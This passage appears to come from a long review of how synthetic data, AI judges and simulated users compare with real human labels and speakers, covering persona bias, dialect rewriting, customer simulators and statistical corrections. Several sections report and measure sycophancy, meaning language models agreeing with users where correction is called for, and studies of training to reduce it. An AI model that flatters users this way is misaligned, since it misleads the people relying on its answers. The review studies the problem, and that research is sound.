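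The 13 judges may provide less variety than their number suggests. They used only three underlying models, and Dubois and colleagues found that most of the variation between judges came from the model. Similarly, the more recent *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares AI and human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight AI judges did worse than one small judge trained on human preferences.

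The human labels had lost some variation too. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 people and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices on more than 70% of test questions. They later removed one of the 16, whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

### Whose judgement is the default?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) checked which groups of people AI judges resemble. It compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were on a five-point scale. People rated single texts instead of choosing between answers, but the ratings still show whose standards a judge applies.

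One Reddit comment in the data criticised laws about what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was, and Llama 70B predicted each group's ratings.

| Share giving each rating | 1 (not offensive at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
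| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and women have the same average rating, 2.5, so a dataset of averages would show no difference between them. The men's ratings cluster near the middle, while the women's are split. Llama predicts almost unanimous ratings for women and misses the split. Eight people are too few to establish how men and women in general would rate the comment, but the example shows how a persona can replace a divided group with a single opinion.

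To compare whole distributions, the researchers calculated

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move to match the group) / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match. For the Reddit comment, Llama scored 0.91 as a man and 0.67 as a woman.

Without a persona, every instruction-tuned model (one given extra training to follow requests) matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. These models also matched college-educated raters best, but matched men and women about equally well. A model used as a judge without a persona therefore doesn't rate as an average person would.

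Instruction tuning also seems to reduce variety in ratings. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one rating) to 1 (all five ratings equally likely), instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27 and models without this training averaged 0.92. The instruction-tuned models were better judges overall, but each behaves more like a single confident rater than a population.

### Do personas help?

Adding a persona should move a judge's ratings by as much as the group's ratings actually differ from the average. The next table shows the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models, with the five ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

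| Group | Real difference from average | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The Black persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the female persona produced a difference that hardly existed among real people. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas bring out the models' stereotypes about who takes offence.

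Asking an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black rater made it less similar to real Black raters, by 0.074 on offensiveness and 0.033 across all three tasks. More detailed personas did not help, and the largest drop in similarity, 0.087, came from the persona of a Black woman. Personas did make the judge more similar to White raters and men on average, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and a developer who checked only the overall average would have seen little effect.

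The problem was much smaller for other judgements. No minority persona made results worse on the politeness task. With models that had not been instruction-tuned, personas improved results for every group. All three tasks were in English. Each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for smaller groups are less certain.

### Countries, communities and dialects

Differences between countries can be large enough that no single label is right for everyone. *CuBEs* (2026) asked people from 12 cultures 11 questions about how to judge an AI system's behaviour. The majority answer was the same in all 12 cultures for only one question, and some cultures gave opposite answers to four others.

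AI judges agreed with people most in the cultures where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Low agreement between a judge and a community may therefore mean that the judge represents the community's views poorly, or that the community has no shared view to match.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five AI judges with people from five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. The judges' ratings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with those of Luo raters, but only 0.26 to 0.40 with those of amaXhosa raters. A developer who validated a judge on Luo ratings could not assume it would work for amaXhosa raters.

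*Jury Duty* (2026), which compares AI judges with raters from the United States and mainland China, points out that developers use judges' outputs to train other models. A judge's cultural preferences can also pass to those models.

Dialect could also affect labels if the judge misunderstands the text. Grieve and colleagues argue that language models process a group's language less accurately when their training data contains too little of it. If so, a judge might mislabel answers to a question in AAVE even with no preference among dialects.

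A researcher could test this with the rewriting rules described earlier by showing a judge the same answers after an SAE question and after its AAVE version, then counting how often the preference changes. Any change would be an error if the two questions mean the same thing. The test would cover only what the rules cover, so a judge that passed could still make errors on real speakers' questions.

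### The same qualities, different weights

People can also disagree about an answer even when they see the same strengths and weaknesses in it. Suppose one reply scores 9 for warmth and 5 for accuracy, and another scores 5 and 8. Someone who weights the two qualities equally prefers the first reply, 14 to 13, but someone who counts accuracy twice prefers the second, 21 to 19.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that people often agree about particular qualities of two answers but disagree about which answer is better overall. When two people compared particular qualities of the same answers, they agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 cases (92%). When they compared the answers overall, they agreed in only 246 of 396 (62%). Carelessness is probably not the main cause of the overall disagreement, because it should have affected the particular comparisons too. But the data covers only 23 pairs of answers, and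 the paper classes 21 of them as disagreement cases, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

A rubric has to weigh values the same way for everyone, and its wording can change what a chatbot learns. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied how wording affects sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. They looked for values that might lead a judge to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. A small model trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with the suppressing rubrics.

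The effect is modest, and the researchers had looked for values likely to produce it. Randomly picked values changed the model's behaviour in both directions.

### Templates against flattery

Developers can also try to prevent sycophancy with rules alone. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated training examples from a fixed template:

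1. A program turns an item from an existing dataset into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment.
2. It invents a user with a random name, age and university, who is always a professor with a PhD in linguistics.
3. The user agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, then asks whether the model agrees.
4. The correct answer depends only on whether the claim is true.

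The program removed any claim that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. Without this filter, the model could not have learned to rely on its own knowledge instead of the user's opinion.

After this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models stopped agreeing with plainly wrong sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, even though the training data contained no arithmetic. But the smallest model began to agree with every wrong sum.

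The training therefore carried over to new subjects, but the test questions had almost the same form as the training questions. In both, a user stated an opinion and the model chose from a list of answers. The template varies the user's name but leaves out most of what people do when they want agreement, such as telling one side of a story or objecting to the first reply.

### From templates to conversations

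Later studies give little reason to think a fixed template is enough. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with two small Gemma models. The table shows how often the models chose the sycophantic answer.

| Test | Smaller model: before | Smaller model: after | Larger model: before | Larger model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on language research | 91% | 49% | 99% | 99% |
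| Survey on philosophy | 90% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Survey on politics | 50% | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Open-ended questions | 37% | 48% | 33% | 41% |

The surveys resemble the template, and the smaller model improved most on one of them. Both models did worse on the open-ended questions, but the smaller model made only three more sycophantic choices out of 27, and the larger one two more. This is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of improvement. Even on these questions, the models chose between two finished replies instead of writing their own. The researchers used the template method as a baseline for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning the baseline.

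The method still works well when the test matches the training data. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, found it comparable to their own method, which reduced the share of true-or-false answers that changed under pressure to 4%, from 23%. They did not measure open-ended replies.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defends templates for a narrower purpose, as controlled tests that help identify the mechanism inside a model, and then checks its results on less artificial tests.

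Anthropic used real conversations to design synthetic training data for relationship advice. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back against its advice, and in 9% of conversations without pushback. It identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail, and built the synthetic conversations around them.

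Anthropic then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and the rate also fell in other areas. This is better evidence that the training carried over than a multiple-choice test would be, but Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the change came from the new data, because much else differed between the models. Another Claude model did most of the grading, and it may share some blind spots with the copy that graded the training replies.

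### The case for ignoring disagreement

Some developers have good reasons not to imitate human variation. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare answers from the researchers' chatbots with those of an OpenAI model.

| Training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 judges, 25% of labels reversed | 43% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| People | 55% |

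The labels that best imitated human inconsistency produced a chatbot slightly worse than the starting model, while labels from the consistent judge produced a clear improvement. Realistic noise helps predict how a training method will behave with human labels, but it is a poor choice for someone who only wants a better chatbot. Human labels still did best, even though they were much less consistent than GPT-4's.

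Recent model judges can agree with the majority more often than individual people agree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time. Part of such a difference comes from how agreement is calculated. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but two randomly chosen people will agree only 52% of the time. The judge scores higher because it never takes the minority's side, so a test of agreement alone can favour labels that contain no disagreement.

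LLM judges can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

Synthetic judges can have the same biases as people. This weakens another argument for using them, which is that human labels contain biases nobody should want to copy. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human preferences as a noisy target because of such biases. In the AlpacaFarm data, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since longer answers can contain more useful information, but replacing people with models did not remove it.

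Sycophancy is the bias that developers mention most often, and the evidence that human preferences cause it is weaker than they once thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before they learned from preferences.

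Whether a disagreement is an error depends partly on the question. Someone who prefers the answer that 1 + 1 = 956446 has made a mistake, and a developer loses nothing by removing the label. But no fact determines how polite an email is, so overruling the minority on that question means choosing one group's standard. Asking the same people again would help to identify careless answers, since people should repeat a firm preference but usually not a slip. A stable preference can still be a bias, though, so repeating the question doesn't show which preferences a chatbot ought to follow.

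How much people favour agreeable replies can vary between datasets. When users made moral or personal claims that the researchers' grader classed as invalid, people in Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on answers, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, people favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The two projects used different questions, instructions and people, so the contrast may not come from the raters' values alone. Even so, a developer trying to remove a human bias towards flattery would find a strong one in Chatbot Arena and almost none in Community Alignment.

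## Does replacing the rules with a language model restore the variation?

Hand-written rules can only produce forms that someone has written down. Language models learn from text by a great many people, so they could in principle supply the words, habits and opinions that the rules lack. Developers now use them to write dialect text, play customers in tests of AI systems, and answer questions as particular kinds of people. Comparisons with real people suggest that the models fill some of the gaps but simulate people who are too alike.

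### Dialect from three examples

*EnDive* used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rewrite questions from 12 existing tests in five dialects, giving it three example sentences from the eWAVE atlas for each dialect. Native speakers rated a random sample of 120 rewritten texts for meaning, fluency and formality. The average scores for every dialect were at least 6.02 out of 7.

There is less evidence that this method is better than rules. The native speakers rated only GPT-4o's versions, so no person compared them with Multi-VALUE's. Three language models did, and in most tests they preferred GPT-4o's version more than 90% of the time. However, one of the three was GPT-4o. GPT-4o's versions didn't clearly have a more varied vocabulary either. On a set of school maths problems, they scored 0.720 for lexical diversity in AAVE, against 0.710 for Multi-VALUE. In Jamaican English, Multi-VALUE scored higher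 (0.678 against 0.664).

To make the test harder, the project also removed any text that was too similar to the SAE original. For Indian English, this removed more than half of the texts in 8 of the 12 tests. Real speakers often write sentences that differ little from SAE, so the remaining texts overstate how much the dialect differs from it.

### Rules that a model applies

Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, kept the rules but had people check them and a language model apply them. They covered nine national varieties of English, including Nigerian, Irish and Canadian. AAVE was not among them. Their method has four main steps:

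1. The team takes grammatical features from eWAVE, while language models with web search suggest differences in vocabulary and spelling.
2. Native linguists and other native speakers rate how common each feature is, and decide whether a chatbot should use it.
3. Language models write conversations in SAE between a user and a chatbot.
4. A model rewrites each conversation, applying the grammatical rules one at a time because models otherwise tend to slip back into standard grammar.

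The new ratings agreed with eWAVE's for only 34% of the grammatical features. The method also covers vocabulary, which Multi-VALUE leaves out. In Irish English, for example, it turns "linen closet" into "hot press".

When the word list had no entry, the model sometimes used words or spellings from a better-known variety. It put the British spelling "organise" into Canadian text and the British word "aubergine" into Australian text, although Australians say "eggplant". The team added another round of checks, guided by the human ratings, to undo such changes.

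For six of the dialects, three native speakers compared the results with those of Trans-EnV, a 2025 system in which a language model applies eWAVE's rules without these human checks. They preferred the new version in 98.8% of comparisons. Trans-EnV was a weak baseline. For example, its Australian chatbot opened one reply with "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" The speakers were told to pick the less bad version if both were bad, and they saw no real conversations, so the result doesn't show how close the new text is to real speech.

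Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on their synthetic data and asked it to identify dialects. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to about 90% on new synthetic conversations with a single exchange, and from 38.9% to 58.3% on real texts from six countries. The training carried over to real text, but the synthetic dialects were much easier to recognise than the real ones. The difference may partly reflect the kind of text, since the real examples were not conversations with a chatbot.

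The method also shares some of its predecessors' weaknesses. Like Multi-VALUE, it turns each rating into a fixed probability and applies the features independently. It makes one random draw per conversation for each grammatical rule, so a simulated speaker is more consistent than if it drew again for every sentence. But this can make the speaker too consistent. In one Australian example, all three uses of "you" become "youse", whereas real speakers often alternate between forms. The three raters for Nigerian English came from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds, but a majority vote merged their answers into one national profile.

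### Features a chatbot should understand but not use

The raters in the *DialectLLM* project decided that a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of eWAVE's grammatical features, depending on the dialect, even if its users use them. For example, every rater recognised "like" as a common filler ("I am, like, really tired") and said a chatbot should avoid it.

Other native speakers then compared two versions of the chatbot's replies, one with all the features that users might produce and one with only the approved features. They preferred the restricted version in 80.65% of pairs and the full version in 4.23%. Opinion was less one-sided for Indian English, where 41% of comparisons produced no clear preference.

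Earlier systems applied the same rules to both sides of a conversation. Training on such data could teach a chatbot to mimic its users when it only needs to understand them. AAVE speakers may also object to the mimicry. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* reports that Finch and colleagues found in 2025 that AAVE speakers rated chatbots lower as the density of AAVE features in the replies rose. The paper still argues that models should be able to adapt to an AAVE speaker without being told to. This disagreement is about how a chatbot should talk, whereas a model that plays a person needs to use whatever features that person would use.

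### Too little dialect, or too much

Without rules to follow, models can use dialect features too little or too much. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* had models write 50 versions of the next turn for each of 100 excerpts from real conversations. For 61 excerpts, none of GPT-4.1 mini's 50 versions contained any of the five AAVE features.

Each model's attempts also resembled one another, scoring between 0.71 and 0.84 on a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1. There is no human score for comparison, because nobody asked people to write 50 versions. Some repetition was inevitable, since every attempt started from the same one-line summary of what the speaker says next. But the summary can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash became more repetitive when it reasoned before answering (0.82, against 0.71 without reasoning). Reasoning also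 made it use fewer AAVE features.

Other model-written text sounds more like AAVE than real AAVE does. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated how far they agreed that a text contained AAVE features. For continuations of interviews, the average was 1.18 for a GPT model and 0.18 for the original speakers. For tweets, it was 0.99 for the GPT model and −0.57 for the originals, so raters tended to disagree that the real tweets contained AAVE features. A rater who expects obvious features may therefore find an exaggerated imitation more convincing than ordinary speech.

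The direction of the error can depend on the model. Dunlap and McCoy counted "ain't" in real interviews and in imitations by three models. People used it 85 times per 10,000 sentences, Gemma 2 used it 254 times, and GPT-4o mini used it less than once. All three models, however, used fewer double negatives than people did. These are small models from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a researcher who had tried only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

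### From scripted customers to improvised ones

A simulated user is harder to build than a dialect rewriter because it has to respond to whatever the dialogue system says. Before language models, researchers trained and tested dialogue systems with rule-based and statistical simulators. A typical hand-written simulator had a goal, such as booking two cinema tickets for Saturday, and a list of facts to give. Rules determined the next fact or question, and a template put it into words. The simulated user couldn't lose patience or misremember a date unless the designer had written a rule for it.

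A language model can improvise all of this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it improvises as people do. The study used τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. First, 451 people in the United States played the customers, producing three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

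To compare the two, the researchers measured features of the customers' messages, such as how many were polite. They scored each feature with

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (model's value + people's value)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 47.6.

The realism index averages six scores, each out of 100. Four average such similarities, one each for the customer's style, the information given, the customer's questions and expressions of certainty, and reactions when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with real and simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that people and models give the agent afterwards.

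| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Questions and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
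| Realism index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

The first column compares groups of people with one another, so it shows roughly the best score a simulator could get. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, but its style was far from human. More capable models were not generally more realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. Realism tended to rise with ability only among the GPT models.

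The index mostly compares averages, so it can miss differences between individual customers. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, the simulator would get a perfect score for politeness, even though some real customers are much more polite than others. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour. It found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, including some real behaviours that were missing from the simulations and some simulated behaviours that real users didn't show.

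### The easy customer

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The person took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

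Simulated customers also complained less. When the agent looked up the wrong booking, one person just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. The researchers found such reactions by searching all the customers' messages for certain words, so these scores include some remarks unrelated to an error.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Success depended on a fixed rule that checked the final state of the shop's or airline's database. People often disagreed with this rule, judging 70.6% of the "failed" conversations successful and 33% of the "successful" ones a failure or only a partial success. The comparison is still informative because the same rule applied to both kinds of customer, but neither success rate shows how often customers felt they got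 what they wanted.

The models also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher for human-likeness on a three-point scale and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again on a five-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so the higher ratings don't simply reflect a tendency to score everything high.

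The human data also has limits. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, and real customers with money at stake might be more careful or more annoyed. GPT-5 screened the conversations for quality, and in a check of 51, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject blunt or careless customers, the real gap is wider than reported.

The newest simulators in the study, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, came out in early 2026, so the scores don't cover later models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites several projects from October 2026, including AutoSim, a simulator designed to improve itself, and UserArena, which tests simulated shoppers on long tasks.

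### One simulator for everyone

Developers usually test an agent with a single simulated user, which can match some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups.

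| Agent's success rate | Age 18–34 | Age 35–54 | Age 55+ | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE speakers | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| AAVE speakers | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with the simulated user was 50%. They included three tasks that it had completed in none of five trials, three that it had completed in one, and so on up to all five. The average with the simulated user therefore matched the average with SAE speakers almost exactly, but was over 10 points higher than the average with AAVE speakers.

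Even for SAE speakers, the averages matched only because errors cancelled out. At a typical difficulty level, the simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Across all the American users, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and in only 39.0% of those it had completed three times out of five with the simulated user.

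Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the agent's true chance of completing a task is 30%, it will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The agent was probably unlucky on some of the "impossible" tasks and would have done better in new trials with the same simulated user. But this luck can't explain the difference between SAE and AAVE speakers, because both groups had the same set of tasks.

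The cause of that difference is less clear. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI, but their design can't separate dialect from race. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers). The steep fall among older AAVE speakers is also uncertain because that group had only 22 people. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

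Running more simulations with the same simulated user would not have revealed the dialect gap. Changing the model that played the user would only have made the gap harder to identify, because that also changes the agent's success rate. On the full set of shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference almost as large as the one between the two groups of Americans.

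### Lives that sound alike

Developers can ask a model to play many different people by giving it a different persona each time. Dunlap and McCoy had three models tell 1,000 life stories each, as African American men and women from various cities. They read ten stories from each model and found the same phrases and themes repeated, such as an absent father, a violent neighbourhood, and an escape through basketball or the army. The tone was often more cheerful than in real interviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini's sentences averaged 0.26 and people's averaged 0.135. Thirty stories are too few to measure how much variety was lost, but changing the persona's city or gender evidently didn't produce a very different life story.

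Other studies measure the loss of variation directly. Peng and colleagues' simulated survey respondents varied less than the people they imitated. The chat models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested tended to put most of their probability on a single rating.

A model that favors likely answers can produce combinations of answers that few real people would give. Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions, and 70% of a group says yes to each one, independently of their other answers. A model that always gives the most likely answer will produce only people who say yes to everything, but just 2.8% of the real group would do that (0.7^10). About 70% of them would say yes to six to eight questions. Real models choose answers with some randomness, so they are less extreme, but any extra weight on the likelier answer still makes people who say yes to everything more common than they are in the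 real group.

The same thing may happen with life stories. Each detail could be fairly common in a model's training text, while a life with all of them is rare.

### Missing forms and overused ones

A rule-based generator never produces a form that its rules leave out, however much text it generates. A language model can usually produce the form but may do so too rarely, in which case generating more text yields a few examples while the typical forms remain far too common. A designer can fix a rule-based generator by adding the missing rule. Fixing a language model means correcting its frequencies, which requires knowing how often real people use each form.

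Both faults can make an AI system look better than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* reports that Lin and colleagues (2025) found models' scores on reasoning problems fell considerably less when AAVE features were added by rule than when people rewrote the problems in AAVE. The rules had presumably missed some of what made the human versions difficult. The simulated customers were clear and patient, which removed a different kind of difficulty.

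*DialectLLM* combines rules with a language model. The rules stop the model from reverting to standard grammar, and the model supplies words and spellings that the rules lack. Neither contributes information about how individual speakers differ.

### Do profiles and extra training help?

The evidence on detailed profiles is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *SimulatorArena*, in which simulators agreed better with human evaluations when given a profile of the user. In a small trial of their own, Zhou's team told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The table gives the results for 50 tasks.

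| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Realism index | not reported | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and withheld more, as instructed, but it expressed too much uncertainty and became less realistic overall. A narrower instruction may be safer, since Seshadri and colleagues found that telling a simulated user to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. Giving a model only a demographic label is less promising, because the studies they review found inconsistent gains and some reliance on stereotypes.

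Training on real conversations should help more, because the model learns from examples of how people write instead of from a description. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of research on simulated environments, reports that Naous and colleagues trained models on the users' side of real chats. AI assistants did substantially worse with these simulated users, which suggests, according to the survey, that more cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses.

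But an assistant can also do worse because the simulated user doesn't follow its task properly. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or write like people, including UserLM-8B. Their realism scores ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, below those of the best general models. The assistant succeeded less often with all four than with real people, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following the task. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. At least three of the four models were small, and none was trained on conversations from this study, so the results don't show what a larger model could learn from real customers.

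Combining simulators is another option. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* pairs simulators with complementary behaviours and describes this as an initial step towards covering the range of real users.

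## How much human data is needed to correct synthetic data?

Combining simulators may cover more of what real users do, but researchers still need data from real users to find out what the combination gets wrong. If they needed as much human data as synthetic data, generating the synthetic data would be pointless. A small human sample can sometimes correct a large synthetic one, depending on the kinds of errors in the synthetic data and who is in the human sample.

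### Subtracting a known bias

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. A researcher collects synthetic answers for a large set of items, and both human and synthetic answers for a small random sample. For an average, the method calculates

corrected average = synthetic average on the large set + average of (human answer − synthetic answer) on the paired items

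Suppose a language model rates 10,000 chatbot replies, 80% of them favorably. Then 200 people each rate one additional reply, and the model rates those replies too. If the people rate 65% of them favorably and the model rates 80% favorably, the model's figure is 15 points higher. Subtracting 15 points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

This matches the estimate from the 200 people alone. The synthetic ratings change the estimate only when the 200 replies are unusual. If the model had rated 84% of them favorably, they would probably have been better than most replies. The difference would then be −19 points and the estimate 61%.

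What the synthetic ratings can add is precision. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is

√(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the synthetic ratings / 10,000)

The table shows two ways in which a model could be 15 points too favourable.

| Of the 200 paired replies | Disagreement on 25% | Disagreement on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both like | 120 | 130 |
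| Only the model likes | 40 | 30 |
| Only the person likes | 10 | 0 |
| Neither likes | 30 | 40 |
| Corrected estimate | 65% | 65% |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |

With 25% disagreement, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points, the same as the 200 people alone would give, so the 10,000 synthetic ratings add no precision. If the disagreement is 15% and always in the same direction, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 350 people.

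The correction removes the same bias in both cases. But when the model sometimes errs in the other direction too, its errors vary more from reply to reply, so 200 pairs give a rougher estimate of the bias. Generating more synthetic ratings would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the standard errors at about 3.4 and 2.5 points.

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving the synthetic answers less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weights are about 0.5 for the model with 25% disagreement and 0.8 for the other, and they lower the standard errors to 3.1 and 2.5 points. With this weighting, the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the human answers alone.

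### How many human answers it saves

With the best weight and plenty of synthetic data, the share of human answers saved equals the squared correlation between human and synthetic answers. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used this to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another. An off-the-shelf judge saved up to 12.2% of the human labels. A judge with extra training on human preferences saved up to 24.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

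Social surveys show similarly modest gains. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 opinion and health outcomes from two American surveys, using background data from a much larger census survey. For estimates of averages, models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding about 7% to 12% more people to the samples would have. Language models answering as the respondents improved it less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions.

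A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people like 95% of replies and a judge approves 95% at random. They will agree about 90% of the time, but the judge's verdict on a reply contains no information about whether a person would like it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can happen at any level of agreement short of 100%. They also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers are often in that position when they use an older model to test their newest one.

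Researchers sometimes do better without synthetic labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studies how labels from language models can lead to wrong scientific conclusions. It found that even 100 human labels produced fewer false positives than labels from models. Some statistical corrections reduced false positives but increased the number of real effects missed.

### Correcting the training, too

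Subtracting 15 points from the average doesn't change the 10,000 synthetic ratings, so a chatbot trained on them would still learn from overly favourable feedback. Adding the 200 human ratings would barely help, since the combined set would still be 79.7% favourable.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the correction during training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their method calculates the loss (how badly the chatbot fits the labels) on the AI labels, uses pairs of answers labelled by both the AI and people to estimate how much of the loss comes from differences between them, and subtracts that part. It also reweights the human-labelled pairs if their answers came from a different model. In tests on summaries, dialogue and positive-sounding text, the results came close to those of training on human labels alone.

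However, each statistic needs its own correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions for medians and for the relationships between variables. Correcting the average does not correct the spread between people, much as matching the rate of language switching in synthetic sentences did not put the switches in the right places.

### Sending the hard cases to people

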